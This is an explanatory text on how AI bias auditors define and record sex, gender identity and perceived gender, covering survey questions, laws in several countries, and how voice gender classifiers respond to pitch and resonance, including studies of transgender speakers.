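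The committee wants researchers to report gender by default and never to ask for sex at birth on its own. Sullivan, whose review for the UK government recommended recording sex by default, would ask about transgender identity in a separate question. Both proposals ask people for two answers, and they disagree mainly over which one researchers should require and report. Some intersex advocates also support a question about sex at birth. InterAction, an Australian intersex rights organisation, prefers "sex recorded at birth" because people can answer it consistently whatever their sex characteristics. It opposes adding "intersex" to the list of answers because it considers confining intersex people to a single category disrespectful.

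### Navarro's objection to separate questions

Australia's 2021 census asked only for sex and offered "non-binary sex" as an answer, which confused people because "nonbinary" usually describes gender identity. The Australian Bureau of Statistics could not use the answers, and it randomly assigned the 43,220 people who had chosen only that option to male or female. The bureau says in *Non-binary sex in the 2021 Census* that capturing sex and gender accurately requires separate questions, with a third about variations of sex characteristics. Mcguirk (2026) reported in *Australia adds optional gender identity and sexual orientation questions to census* that the census of 11 August 2026 added the first question about gender identity, which was optional and only for people aged 16 or over.

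Five days before the census, Danielle Navarro published an essay against this approach, *Separating sex and gender is statistical malpractice* (Navarro, 2026). She is a statistician who analyses clinical trials, a former academic psychologist and a transgender woman. She argues that asking for birth sex separately exposes transgender people and spoils the data.

Navarro's example is a form she filled in for a new doctor, which had a compulsory question about the sex on her birth certificate and an optional one about her gender. She truthfully answered "male" to the first. The doctor's screen showed her gender, but the software printed the sex field on a form for a blood test, which revealed to the laboratory that she was transgender. She has seen similar leaks from employers' records, the electoral roll and company databases, but concedes that the evidence of how often this happens is anecdotal.

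People who expect such leaks have a reason to give a false answer. Navarro predicts that very few transgender women who have medically transitioned will answer the census question about birth sex honestly, while many nonbinary people won't mind it. Suppose a sample contains 100 transgender women and 100 nonbinary people, and 80 of the transgender women answer "female" to both questions. The auditor would count those 80 as cisgender women and conclude that nonbinary people outnumber transgender women five to one. A larger sample would not correct this, because one group gives false answers more often than the other.

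Making the sex question compulsory and the gender question optional adds to the problem. If many cisgender people skip the gender question, researchers will use the more complete sex column. Transgender people who reported their birth sex will then appear under it in almost every analysis, which gives them another reason not to report it.

Navarro also expects the question to affect later answers. A transgender woman who has just had to call herself male may leave the survey or answer carelessly out of anger. In the survey of attitudes to voice assistants described earlier, her low trust score might partly reflect her annoyance with the researchers. Navarro also thinks researchers gain little from the question. The two columns match for nearly everyone, so researchers can use either one to compare women with men, and most studies include too few transgender people to draw conclusions about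 them.

She therefore advises most researchers to ask one optional question about "sex/gender" and let people interpret it as they like. She says those who need to know who is transgender should explain why and ask directly. She makes an exception for some drug trials, where researchers need data about hormone treatment that neither a sex nor a gender question would provide. She also accepts that the full standard suits the bureau's own purposes.

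The best reply is that the questions did well in tests. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Testing of questions on gender, sexual orientation and variations of sex characteristics* (2024) reports that people understood and accepted the gender question about as well as the one on sex. The American rates of missing and changed answers are also low. Holtzman and Saperstein add that asking for birth sex keeps new data comparable with old data and helps researchers find people with a transgender history who don't call themselves transgender. Navarro's direct question would miss Bea if she thinks of herself simply as a woman.

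This evidence doesn't settle whether transgender people answer truthfully. A false answer still counts as a response, and someone may repeat it two years later. Most respondents are also cisgender, so false answers from transgender people barely affect the totals. If 0.5% of respondents were transgender and half of them misreported their birth sex, those false answers would make up only 0.25% of the total. The National Academies committee knew of no study that had compared people's answers with their original birth certificates. Navarro has no count of false answers either, so her prediction is plausible but untested.

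Some supporters of the Australian questions accept part of her complaint. Equality Australia's *Census FAQ* (2026) concedes that the question about birth sex "will be upsetting for some people". It says people who don't want to disclose their sex at birth can write any term in the free-text box and still be counted as transgender by writing, for example, "trans woman" under gender.

The two sides agree more about where to ask these questions. The committee warns that asking for birth sex may be inappropriate where nobody can guarantee privacy, such as at work. Holtzman and Saperstein say the same about applications for basic social services, and suggest asking there for current gender, alone or with a yes-or-no question about transgender history. They still disagree with Navarro about medical care. The committee considers birth sex crucial for a clinic to know, whereas Navarro would keep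 it off the intake form and let doctors enter it in private notes once a patient trusts them.

For an AI audit, this suggests asking both questions, with answers optional, in a confidential study whose participants know why the researchers want the information. The case for asking about birth sex is much weaker when an audit uses job applications or named customer accounts.

An answer that appears to be self-reported may come from somebody else. The Australian Bureau of Statistics notes that one person usually completes the Australian census for a whole household. If a parent doesn't know that their adult child is nonbinary, the answer they enter will reflect their own belief about the child's gender.

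### What a sex marker in a record means

The sex marker on a document usually begins as the sex recorded at birth. Its later meaning depends on whether the holder could change it and what evidence the authorities required.

In the UK, a transgender person with a Gender Recognition Certificate can get a new birth certificate showing a different sex. Sex Matters' *Data matters* says that the sex on a person's birth certificate is often called "legal sex", and that the tax authority requires employers to record it. A British payroll file therefore contains sex at birth for most employees and the legally recognised gender for those with a Gender Recognition Certificate. People can change the marker on a British passport with a doctor's letter instead of a Gender Recognition Certificate, so one person's passport and payroll entry may differ. Sex Matters, which campaigns for organisations to record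 biological sex where it is relevant, stresses that they need not limit themselves to legal sex.

The rules also change over time. From 2021, Americans could choose the marker on their passport without medical evidence, and from 2022 they could choose "X". The government ended both options in January 2025, and in November 2025 the Supreme Court allowed it to apply the new policy while a legal challenge continued. An "F" on a passport from 2023 shows what the holder chose, while on one issued under the new policy it means the government considers the holder female by birth. An auditor who copies markers from documents should therefore also record the country and date of issue.

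The form that records the marker can also lose information. The Home Office's guidance *Ask users for their sex or gender* tells designers of British government services to match the answer options to the documents their users hold. For example, a service that accepts foreign passports needs an "X or other" option.

The recruitment platform Prolific doesn't offer that option in its basic sex field. According to Sanchez and colleagues, it asks for the sex on participants' official documents and allows only male or female, though people can add their gender identity and transgender history separately. Somebody whose passport is marked "X" can't answer accurately. A transgender man whose passport is marked "male" gives the same answer to the sex and gender questions, so he wouldn't be counted among the 34 of 1,047 people in the Prolific sample described earlier whose entries didn't match. Researchers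 therefore can't use such mismatches to count transgender participants.

Researchers can recruit participants through Prolific and then ask them again about their sex and gender. Gordon (2023), in *What role does gender play in economic decisions*, interviewed Helena Fornwagner, a researcher who did this for an experiment with transgender and cisgender participants. She wanted to know whether sex or gender better explained people's economic choices, so the sex recorded on their documents would not have been enough on its own.

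Researchers sometimes use a column labelled as one variable to measure another. Medical Xpress (2023) describes a study of 487,600 people in UK Biobank, a British health database that holds both their chromosomal sex and the sex they reported. The researchers treated reported sex as a proxy for current gender. Reported sex differed from chromosomal sex for about 200 people, or 0.04%, and the researchers could identify the reason in about 70% of those cases. In this database, reported sex is therefore an excellent guide to chromosomal sex. It is a less certain guide to gender identity, because a transgender participant who saw the word "sex" might well have answered with the sex recorded at birth.

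### Voice actors labelled by their agencies

Some labels come from unofficial records. Kato (2026), in *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, studied whether software can tell which actor a recording comes from, which might help actors find unauthorised AI copies of their voices. The data covered 1,168 Japanese voice actors. Kato took gender labels from talent agencies' websites, some of which list women and men on separate pages.

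Kato calls this "presented gender" and says that the actors did not supply the labels. An agency's list shows how the agency presents an actor to clients, which may reflect what the actor asked for, what the agency assumed, or which parts it hopes to book the actor for. The label can also differ from the gender a listener would perceive in a single clip. A woman who often plays young boys is still listed on the women's page, even if strangers who heard her in one of those roles would think she was a boy.

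The result depended strongly on the software. Each system turns a voice into a list of numbers and looks for the actor whose recordings have the most similar numbers. These are the percentages of recordings that two systems matched to the wrong actor:

| System | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on general English speech | 24.5 | 6.3 |
| Trained on Japanese voice actors | 2.1 | 2.9 |

Both rows use the same actors and labels, so labelling mistakes alone probably don't explain why the gap is 18 percentage points in one row and almost zero in the other. The second system's training data included some of the actors, but the women's disadvantage also disappeared among actors whose names Kato did not find in that data. The difference in training is a plausible cause, although the systems may also differ in other ways, such as the mix of women and men they learned from.

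The labels limit what the figures show. Kato could label only the 458 actors whose agencies sorted their pages by gender, and these actors may differ from the other 710. Kato also warns that the size of the gap depends on how many similar voices each actor competes with, and nobody knows how many of the unlabelled competitors are women. None of the agencies Kato surveyed published a nonbinary category, so the study gives no error rate for nonbinary actors. An agency may list an actor as a woman even though it knows the actor is nonbinary, or without ever having asked.

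### What annotators can supply

Annotators have usually never met the people they label. Someone who hears a four-second clip and types "female" is recording perceived gender, whatever the column is called. Sanchez and colleagues recommend that dataset creators disclose this when they could not ask the speakers. Human annotators labeled some of the datasets the paper covers and gender classifiers labeled others, but a user who sees only "male" and "female" can't tell those labels from the speakers' own answers.

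The annotators may believe they are recording something else. One might think she is hearing the speaker's sex, while another tries to guess how the speaker identifies. Both are judging from the same voice, so both may be wrong about a speaker like Anna.

Annotators' impressions also depend on what they know. The *Gender Shades* annotators had names and titles as well as photographs, so they could use information that the audited software never received. In a voice audit, a listener who has only the clip is working from information closer to what the program receives. A listener who also sees the speaker's name will label Anna correctly as a woman, but that label is weaker evidence of how she sounds.

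Majority votes hide disagreement. If five people listen to Anna and three say "male" while two say "female", the dataset will probably contain only "male", just as it would if all five had said "male". Keeping the five votes would let an auditor check whether a dictation program makes more mistakes with voices that listeners find hard to classify.

Interviewers can act as annotators too. The European Social Survey long relied on them to identify each respondent's gender. In 2023, it added a question in 31 countries that let respondents report their own gender identity, with options beyond man and woman (Trans Safety Network, 2026). A researcher who combines the older column with the new one without noting the difference would be mixing perceived gender with gender identity.

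Annotators' impressions are still the right data when the suspected bias depends on how people sound or look to others.

### Laws that fix the variable

Auditors can't always choose their labels freely, because some laws specify what a column must contain and others restrict whether an organisation may collect the data.

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year and must publish a summary. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, but in December 2025 the state comptroller judged its enforcement ineffective. The auditor divides the share of each group that the tool selects by the highest share for any group. If a tool selects 60% of men and 48% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8.

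The law uses the categories from the EEO-1, a federal form on which larger employers report their workforce as male or female. It leaves open what the two categories mean, so applicants may answer with their birth sex, their document marker or their gender identity. The city doesn't allow auditors to infer missing answers and requires them to report how many people they left out because the category was unknown.

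Executive Order 14168, which President Trump issued in January 2025, defines sex for the federal government as an unchangeable biological classification, male or female. It bars agencies from asking for gender identity on forms that require a person's sex. The agency that runs the EEO-1 then removed employers' option to report nonbinary staff separately. Holtzman and Saperstein, writing in June 2026, still describe the order as binding on the government and add that federal funding rules may restrict how researchers measure gender. They also cite a 2026 report by the Williams Institute, a research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, on the removal of gender identity questions from federal surveys. A private company can still ask its users about gender identity, but it will have fewer recent federal figures to compare their answers with.

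The UK Supreme Court ruled in April 2025, in *For Women Scotland v The Scottish Ministers*, that "sex" in the Equality Act 2010 means biological sex, and that a Gender Recognition Certificate doesn't change a person's sex under the Act. The court did not order every organisation to record birth sex. But an employer that checks its hiring tool for sex discrimination under the Act can no longer assume that legal sex from the payroll is the right variable for everyone. The court also said that a transgender woman can claim sex discrimination if someone treats her worse because they perceive her as a woman, so perceived gender still matters to an audit under the Act.

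In *Mousse*, decided in January 2025, the EU's Court of Justice applied data protection law to customers' titles. A French campaign group had objected that the railway company SNCF Connect made customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when they bought tickets online. The court held that the company did not need a customer's title to sell a ticket and could use a neutral greeting instead. Companies in the EU therefore can't routinely require titles just to address their customers, so auditors who have used titles as a proxy for gender may find that data missing. The ruling doesn't prevent a company from asking people to volunteer their gender for an audit.

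*Deldits*, decided in March 2025, concerned an Iranian refugee in Hungary whom the asylum register listed as female although he identified as a man. The court held that authorities must correct inaccurate data about gender identity and may not demand proof of surgery. Whether an entry is accurate depends on why the authority collected it. The court reasoned that if the purpose was to identify the man, the entry would seem to refer to the gender he lived in, not the one recorded at birth. A medical study that openly collected sex at birth could presumably defend that entry as accurate likewise. An organisation that never wrote down its purpose would find either kind of entry harder to defend.

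A multinational company can't satisfy all these rules with one undefined column. Bea would be male on an American federal form and under the British Equality Act. If she had a Gender Recognition Certificate, she would be female in a British payroll file, and an EU register kept to identify her would probably have to list her as female too.

### A template for documenting a gender field

Sanchez and colleagues end their review with questions for researchers, including how they collected demographic information and what gaps their dataset has. An auditor can answer most of these questions in a short table published with the data. Specific column names such as "gender_self_reported" or "gender_perceived_by_listeners" are also harder to misread than "gender". In the table below, the dictation audit is invented and the other example uses details from Kato.

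| Entry | Dictation audit | Voice-actor study |
|---|---|---|
| Variable | Sex recorded at birth and gender identity, in separate columns | Gender under which an agency presents the actor |
| Reason for choosing it | To see whose speech the program mishears | Available from public web pages |
| Who supplied it | The speakers | Talent agencies |
| Exact question, or cues used | Both questions, quoted in full | Placement on a women's or men's page |
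| Answers allowed | Listed for each question, including "prefer not to say" | Female, male |
| Place and date | United Kingdom, March 2026 | Japan; a log records the time of each download |
| Legal rules that apply | UK data protection law | Japanese copyright and personal information law |
| Missing labels | 6 of 200 speakers declined | 710 of 1,168 actors |
| Questions it can't answer | How listeners perceive each voice | How the actors identify; errors for nonbinary actors |

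## What a classifier trained on voice can and cannot infer

An auditor whose speech dataset has no gender labels can generate them with a voice gender classifier. Developers often report accuracies of 97% or more, meaning that the output usually matches the labels in a test set. But for most speakers, sex, gender identity and perceived gender would all give the same label, so a high score doesn't show which of the three the classifier predicts. To work that out, an auditor needs to know how voices differ and how the model uses those differences.

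### How a voice comes to sound male or female

Air from the lungs vibrates the vocal folds, two bands of tissue in the larynx. The speed of the vibration is the fundamental frequency, or F0, which listeners hear as pitch. The vocal tract, the passage from the vocal folds to the lips, then strengthens some frequencies more than others. These strengthened frequencies, called resonances or formants, can make two voices at the same pitch sound quite different.

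Puberty changes both the vocal folds and the vocal tract. According to *Effect of sex hormones on human voice physiology*, the vocal folds reach an average length of 1.6 cm in males and 1.0 cm in females, and the vocal tract reaches an average of 16.9 cm in males and 14.1 cm in females. The male tract is longer partly because men are taller and partly because the male larynx moves further down the neck at puberty.

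Longer, thicker folds vibrate more slowly. *Spontaneous Voice Gender Imitation Abilities in Adult Speakers* gives an average pitch of about 120 Hz for men and 200 Hz for women. A longer tract brings the resonances closer together, roughly as in a simple tube:

spacing in Hz = 34,000 ÷ (2 × length in cm)

The 34,000 is the speed of sound in centimetres per second. A tract of 16.9 cm gives a spacing of about 1,006 Hz, and one of 14.1 cm about 1,206 Hz. Researchers often use the formula in reverse to estimate a speaker's vocal tract length from a recording. They measure the sound, not the throat, so a speaker who reshapes their mouth changes the estimate.

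*Testosterone therapy masculinizes speech and gender presentation in transgender men* (Hodges-Simeon, Grail and colleagues, 2021) measured three groups of speakers.

| Group | Speakers | Average pitch | Estimated vocal tract length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender women | 32 | 192.5 Hz (133.4–238.6) | 15.0 cm (13.7–16.6) |
| Cisgender men | 34 | 110.6 Hz (89.5–151.8) | 16.9 cm (15.3–19.0) |
| Transgender men taking testosterone | 30 | 116.8 Hz (93.7–150.9) | 15.7 cm (14.3–17.2) |

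The voices of cisgender women and men overlap in pitch between about 133 and 152 Hz. Anna, the invented cisgender woman with a low voice, would be in that range. Vocal tract length overlaps more than pitch does, relative to the gap between the averages.

He, Tang and Xian (2026), in *Acoustic and perceptual evidence relevant to sexual selection in human voice dimorphism*, found a larger gap in average pitch, 97.5 Hz or about four standard deviations, among 80 young Mandarin speakers. If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a cut-off halfway between the averages would sort about 98% of speakers correctly. The gap in formant spacing ranged from 0.75 to 2.07 standard deviations depending on the vowel, and the same calculation gives 65% to 85%. Pitch alone would therefore let a classifier sort nearly all speakers correctly in a sample like this one, made up of people aged about 20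 recorded in a laboratory. He and colleagues state that participants reported their sex and that the study did not assess gender identity.

Anatomy doesn't fully explain gender differences in speech. Before puberty, boys and girls speak at similar pitches but boys have lower resonances, as *Effect of Formant Frequency Spacing on Perceived Gender in Pre-Pubertal Children's Voices* notes, and adults can correctly identify gender from the voices of children as young as four. AIP Publishing, describing research by Barreda and Assmann on children aged 5 to 11, says that gender differences in speech may appear before the anatomical ones, which would mean children learn some of them. Hope, Ward and Lilley, in *Nonbinary American English speakers encode gender in vowel acoustics*, list language, culture, upbringing and individual identity among the influences on these differences. For example, English-speaking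 women tend to pronounce "s" at a higher frequency than men.

Average pitch also differs between languages, so a cut-off that works in one country may work less well in another. For adults in Brazil, *Different measures of fundamental frequency and vocal satisfaction* gives ranges of 80 to 150 Hz for cisgender men and 150 to 250 Hz for cisgender women. These ranges meet at 150 Hz, while those in the American samples above overlap.

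A man's pitch is fairly steady once he is an adult. Fouquet, Pisanski and colleagues (2016), in *Seven and up*, measured the voices of men whom a British documentary series had recorded every seven years from age 7 to 56. Pitch dropped sharply at puberty, and men with relatively high voices tended to keep them.

### What hormones and training change

Testosterone lowers the voice of an adult who did not go through male puberty. Hodges-Simeon and colleagues cite studies in which transgender men's pitch fell by about 60 to 70 Hz after at least three or four months of treatment. In their own sample, which included four people who identified as nonbinary, pitch was statistically indistinguishable from that of cisgender men. Resonance changed less. The estimated vocal tract was still 1.2 cm shorter on average than the cisgender men's, and in 23% of the group it was shorter than in any of the cisgender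 men. The paper also cites a meta-analysis in which 21% of patients had not reached the cisgender male pitch range after a year.

*TMASC* (Wong, 2026) describes a collection of recordings from 66 transmasculine people, meaning people recorded as female at birth whose identity is masculine to some degree. Those who called their own voice "somewhat male" had a lower average pitch than those who called it "very male", so pitch was a poor guide to how masculine the speakers thought they sounded. Pitch was also hard to measure. One widely used program gave an average of 150.7 Hz across the recordings and another gave 119.1 Hz. The first program assigned one speaker an average of 489 Hz, which is almost certainly an error. Participants recorded themselves on their own phones and computers, as many users of voice AI do.

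Oestrogen has no corresponding effect, because it does not shrink vocal folds that have already grown. Transgender women who have been through male puberty therefore rely on training or surgery to change their voices. A voice coach can teach someone to speak at a higher pitch and alter their resonance. Hope and colleagues describe one technique, bringing the tongue forward and spreading the lips, which shortens the vocal tract a little and raises the formants.

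### From a recording to a label

A typical classifier works in four steps. Ellis, Goetze and Christensen (2023) rebuilt one in *Moving towards non-binary gender Identification via analysis of system errors*.

1. The software converts the audio to a standard format and loudness, then measures how much energy each frequency band contains from moment to moment.
2. A neural network turns those measurements into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the voice. Here the list has 256 numbers. Developers usually train this network to tell speakers apart, and none of the numbers stands for pitch alone.
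3. A smaller network combines the list into a single score. During training, an algorithm adjusts this network until its scores match the labels in the training data as closely as possible. The score at which the label changes is the decision boundary.
4. The software converts the score into a probability and outputs a label, usually "male" on one side of 50% and "female" on the other.

A toy classifier with two numbers in place of 256 shows how this treats the invented speakers. Suppose that training has produced this rule:

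score = 0.08 × (155 − pitch in Hz) + 2 × (vocal tract length in cm − 16)

probability of "male" = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

| Speaker | Pitch | Estimated tract length | Score | Probability of "male" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 140 Hz | 15.5 cm | 0.2 | 55% | Male |
| Bea before coaching | 115 Hz | 16.9 cm | 5.0 | 99.3% | Male |
| Bea after coaching | 180 Hz | 16.5 cm | −1.0 | 27% | Female |
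| Casey | 105 Hz | 17.0 cm | 6.0 | 99.8% | Male |

The rule does not use anyone's birth record or identity. Anna, who is cisgender, gets the wrong label by every definition except a listener's impression. Casey, who is nonbinary, cannot get a correct identity label because the model has only two outputs. The 99.8% measures how strongly Casey's voice resembles the voices labelled "male" in training, not the probability that Casey is a man.

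Results can also depend on the choice of embedding. In *No-Shot Text-to-Speech*, Francis, Netzorg and colleagues (2026) used three embedding models to measure how closely cloned voices matched the originals, for 14 speakers who were not cisgender and 14 whom they assumed were cisgender. For one cloning system, one embedding model scored the first group's clones as closer to the originals, another scored the second group's as closer, and the third showed no significant difference.

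Classifiers trained on voice depend mainly on sound. Audio language models also process the words, and *Voice or Stereotype?* (2026) found that these models inferred a speaker's gender from what the speaker said when it went against a gender stereotype.

### Why the training data cannot separate the three variables

Ellis and colleagues trained their classifier on three datasets that got their gender labels in different ways. In VoxCeleb1, a large collection of celebrity speech from YouTube, the labels came from a face recognition network. In Common Voice, volunteers could choose to state their own gender. In TIMIT, an older American collection, participants gave the information when they were recorded. The label "female" was therefore a network's classification of a face for some speakers and the speaker's own answer for others. The classifier was still 99.29% accurate, because the different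 kinds of label agree for nearly everyone.

Because of that agreement, we cannot tell from overall accuracy which variable a classifier has learned. Suppose there are 10,000 test speakers, of whom 9,900 are cisgender and 100 are transgender women or men. Three idealised models each follow one variable perfectly. Listeners hear all the cisgender speakers and half of the transgender speakers as the gender they identify with.

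| The model follows | Accuracy if the labels record sex | Accuracy if the labels record gender identity |
|---|---|---|
| Sex recorded at birth | 100% | 99% |
| Gender identity | 99% | 100% |
| Perceived gender | 99.5% | 99.5% |

The model that predicts recorded sex gets every transgender speaker wrong when the labels record identity, yet it scores 9,900 out of 10,000, or 99%. The model that predicts identity does the same when the labels record sex. Ordinary errors from noise or short clips easily exceed the half-point differences in the table, so buyers can't tell from a reported accuracy of 99% which model they are buying.

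Training has the same problem as testing. An algorithm that adjusts a model to reduce its errors lowers the error rate by at most one percentage point if it gets the 100 transgender speakers right, and not at all if the data contains none. Francis and colleagues write that Common Voice reports almost no participation by transgender people. They also found that the makers of another dataset, GLOBE, had used a classifier to fill in missing gender labels, so a model trained on those labels partly learns to copy that classifier's guesses.

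Calling a voice classifier's output "sex" or "gender" doesn't change the classifier, and the name may not match what researchers meant or what the labels recorded. *Speech-based Age and Gender Prediction with Transformers* (2023) observes that researchers who predict "gender" from speech usually mean biological sex. *Voice analytics in the wild* reports how well software predicts "biological sex", but its labels came from participants who identified as male or female on a form that also offered "non-binary".

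Sex is the main reason that men's and women's voices differ, so it accounts for most of the pattern a voice classifier learns. But the classifier receives only the sound, not what caused it, and applies the same rule to anyone who produces a similar sound. The part of the pattern that comes from the body also depends on which puberty a person went through, which doesn't always match their recorded sex. Even a perfect detector of puberty's effects on the voice would therefore get some people's recorded sex wrong.

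More data from transgender speakers would help a model learn which variable its labels record. *Voice Passing* (Doukhan, Devauchelle and colleagues, 2024) mentions an earlier system with the categories "male", "female" and "transgender" that reached 83% accuracy on its own recordings. But if Casey, who is nonbinary, and a cisgender man sound alike, a model that has only their recordings must give them the same label, however much data it was trained on.

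### The Versatile Voice Dataset

Changing the voice while keeping the speaker the same is a direct way to find out what a classifier responds to. *Speech After Gender* (Netzorg, Cote and colleagues, 2024) does this with the Versatile Voice Dataset, for which three trans-feminine voice teachers recorded themselves reading six sentences in many different voices. (Trans-feminine people were registered male at birth and have an identity that is feminine to some degree.) The teachers, all among the paper's authors, help other people change how their voices sound.

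Each teacher varied pitch, resonance and "weight", a buzzy or rumbling quality that teachers associate with how much of the vocal folds is vibrating. Setting each of the three to low, medium or high gives 27 possible voices. Two teachers recorded all 27, and the third left out two to avoid vocal strain. The recordings last 14.5 minutes in total.

Each teacher varied pitch, resonance and "weight", a buzzy or rumbling quality that teachers associate with how much of the vocal folds is vibrating. Low, medium and high settings of the three give 27 possible voices. Two teachers recorded all 27, and the third left out two to avoid vocal strain. The recordings last 14.5 minutes in total.

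Netzorg and colleagues then trained two classifiers on VCTK, a collection of recordings of ordinary English speakers, using embeddings from the open-source speech toolkits NeMo and SpeechBrain. The classifiers were 99.1% and 97.0% accurate on VCTK speakers held back for testing. On the recordings of each of the three teachers, both classifiers' predictions covered almost the whole scale from 0 (female) to 1 (male).

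The predictions followed the teachers' choices. Each cell below gives the average probability of "male" from NeMo and then from SpeechBrain.

| Pitch | Low resonance | Medium resonance | High resonance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.61 / 0.61 | 0.60 / 0.46 | 0.51 / 0.38 |
| Medium | 0.58 / 0.56 | 0.50 / 0.41 | 0.40 / 0.29 |
| High | 0.52 / 0.55 | 0.48 / 0.40 | 0.32 / 0.25 |

Raising pitch alone left the average prediction slightly on the male side, but raising pitch and resonance together moved it clearly to the female side. Each average combines three speakers and several weight settings, so the averages are closer to the middle than many of the individual predictions.

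Each speaker's birth record and gender identity stayed the same from one voice to the next, so a label that changed between voices cannot have been a measure of either. It described how the speaker sounded in that clip.

Three teachers can't show how often a classifier mislabels transgender people in general. They are experts producing deliberately unusual voices, as an impressionist does, and most people probably never try this. But a voice can also change without performance. *Listener Age and Gender Diversity*, by Brown, Dahl and colleagues, used recordings of one transmasculine speaker made over about a year of hormone treatment, during which his voice changed significantly.

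The same recordings also caused many errors in software that checks whether two clips come from one person. The equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where false matches and missed matches are equally common, rose from 0.64% on VCTK to 21.5% on the teachers' voices with NeMo, and from 1.26% to 29.0% with SpeechBrain. People also struggled in a test where guessing would give 50%. Six untrained listeners were right 59% of the time, and the teachers were right 63% of the time when judging one another's voices.

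### Tests that compare sex with identity in transgender speakers

Doukhan and colleagues provide the clearest test of which variable a classifier's output tracks. They recorded 41 French speakers reading the same short text: 8 cisgender men, 12 cisgender women and 21 transgender women who were having voice therapy. They asked 57 listeners whether each voice was female or male, without mentioning that some speakers might be transgender.

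| Listeners' answer | Cisgender women | Cisgender men | Transgender women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 99.6% | 0% | 47.6% |
| Male | 0.4% | 99.8% | 47.4% |
| Don't know | 0% | 0.2% | 5.0% |

For the cisgender speakers, all three variables have the same value. For the transgender women, a classifier that copied these listeners would match gender identity 47.6% of the time and recorded sex 47.4% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. Listeners heard some of the women as female nearly every time and others as male nearly every time, so the even split doesn't mean that every voice was ambiguous.

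Doukhan and colleagues trained classifiers on ordinary male and female labels, then adjusted the scores to predict the percentage of listeners who would hear a voice as female. Their best model accounted for 94% of the variation in how listeners heard the transgender women, compared with 53% for a model that used only pitch and vocal tract length. The 94% is probably too high, because the team trained about 1,700 models and used the same 41 speakers to adjust the scores and to pick the best model. But an existing classifier with the same adjustment reached 79%. The output therefore matched perceived gender well in a group where it could not have matched sex or identity consistently.

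An American test supports the same conclusion. Bensoussan, Park and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence Tool to Fundamental Frequency*, developed a tool on cisgender voices, which it labelled with 92% accuracy. They then applied it to 42 transgender women who had had voice training, surgery or both. Of the 16 who spoke at an average pitch above 160 Hz, the tool labelled nine female and seven male. If it had detected either gender identity or the sex recorded at birth, it would have given all 16 the same label.

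Gender identity and pitch can be only loosely connected. Hope and colleagues recorded 13 nonbinary speakers, whose average pitch of 168.6 Hz was between the typical averages for men and women. The speakers with the lowest voice (118 Hz) and the highest (224 Hz) both described themselves as transmasculine. Pitch did not correlate significantly with how masculine or feminine the speakers said they were.

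Some vowel sounds correlated with the speakers' descriptions of their gender, even after Hope and colleagues adjusted for vocal tract length. This may mean that gender identity subtly affects pronunciation. But they compared 21 features of speech with six measures of gender, which makes 126 pairs. Eleven pairs passed the usual test of significance, and about six would be expected to pass by chance. The study had 13 speakers, so the result justifies a larger study but is not enough to base a classifier on.

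### How much bodily information survives

A voice does reveal something reliable about the body, although the Versatile Voice Dataset might suggest otherwise. Training does not shorten the vocal folds or lift the larynx permanently, and *Development of voice perception is dissociated across gender cues in school-age children* notes that speakers can change the cues to vocal tract length only to a very limited extent. Hodges-Simeon and colleagues add that keeping up a voice typical of the opposite sex is extremely difficult. Reading six sentences in such a voice is much easier than speaking that way all day.

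In the study, the average estimated vocal tract length of transgender men differed from that of cisgender men by 1.4 standard deviations. If both groups' estimates followed bell curves of equal width, a cut-off halfway between the two averages would classify about 76% of people correctly. Resonance therefore carries information about which puberty a person went through, even when pitch does not.

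A cut-off that picks out 76% of transgender men on testosterone and 24% of cisgender men is much too inaccurate to classify an individual. In a dataset of 10,000 men, of whom 100 are transgender men on testosterone, it would pick out 76 of the 100 and about 2,376 of the 9,900 cisgender men. Only about 3% of the men it picked out would be transgender.

There is less evidence about transgender women. Only two of the studies in the systematic review *Speech therapy for transgender women* measured formants, so it is uncertain how much ordinary training changes resonance. Doukhan's listeners may have split almost evenly because some of the women had traces of male puberty that training could not remove, or because they were at an early stage of therapy. Recordings of the same women before and after therapy would help to distinguish between these explanations.

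Any signal that remains reflects puberty and body size. A transgender woman who had blocked male puberty would lack it, as would the woman with complete androgen insensitivity described earlier, although the gamete definition of sex would count both as male.

### Where classifiers and listeners disagree

If a classifier mostly follows perceived gender, its errors should be cases where it disagrees with listeners. Ellis and colleagues collected the 408 clips their classifier got wrong and mixed in 100 it got right. Eighteen listeners gave 2,411 ratings in all, placing clips on a sliding scale from male to female.

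The listeners agreed with each other much less on the clips that the classifier had got wrong. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete, was 0.10 on those clips and 0.44 on the others. When Ellis and colleagues counted the classifier as another rater, the values were −0.06 and 0.50. The negative value is partly a result of selecting clips on which the classifier contradicted the label.

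However, 94.5% of the listeners' ratings on the same difficult clips fell on the side of the dataset's label, which would mean that the machine missed something most people could hear. Kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when most clips have the same label. The 94.5% is harder to reconcile with the paper's other figure for average disagreement with the labels, 0.378 on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison of 0.10 with 0.44 is more reliable than any single percentage.

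On ten clips, every listener's rating contradicted the dataset's label. Some of those labels are probably wrong. Software assigned the VoxCeleb1 labels from faces, so errors are plausible. Where a label is wrong, the classifier may have been marked wrong only because it agreed with the listeners.

Listeners also use information that a classifier may ignore. In *Effects of Linguistic Context and Intonation on Vocal Gender Perception*, six people judged the gender of 12 speakers, including four transgender women, from ordinary speech and from nonsense with the same intonation. Their accuracy fell when the words had no meaning, while an AI model's accuracy changed less. The study is small, but it suggests that people judge gender partly by what a speaker says.

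### Errors by age and recording device

A classifier can also make more errors for some cisgender speakers than for others. Doukhan and colleagues tested their most accurate male-or-female model on French television and radio speech from speakers in four age groups.

| Age | Accuracy | Men's accuracy minus women's |
|---|---|---|
| 20–35 | 99.3% | −1.0 points |
| 36–50 | 98.6% | −0.6 points |
| 51–65 | 98.2% | +3.1 points |
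| Over 65 | 96.0% | +4.3 points |

The error rate rises from 0.7% among the youngest speakers to 4.0% among the oldest. The model mislabels older women more often than older men, perhaps partly because women's voices tend to deepen after menopause. An auditor who used this model to label a dictation program's customers would count some of the program's errors in transcribing older women as errors in transcribing men.

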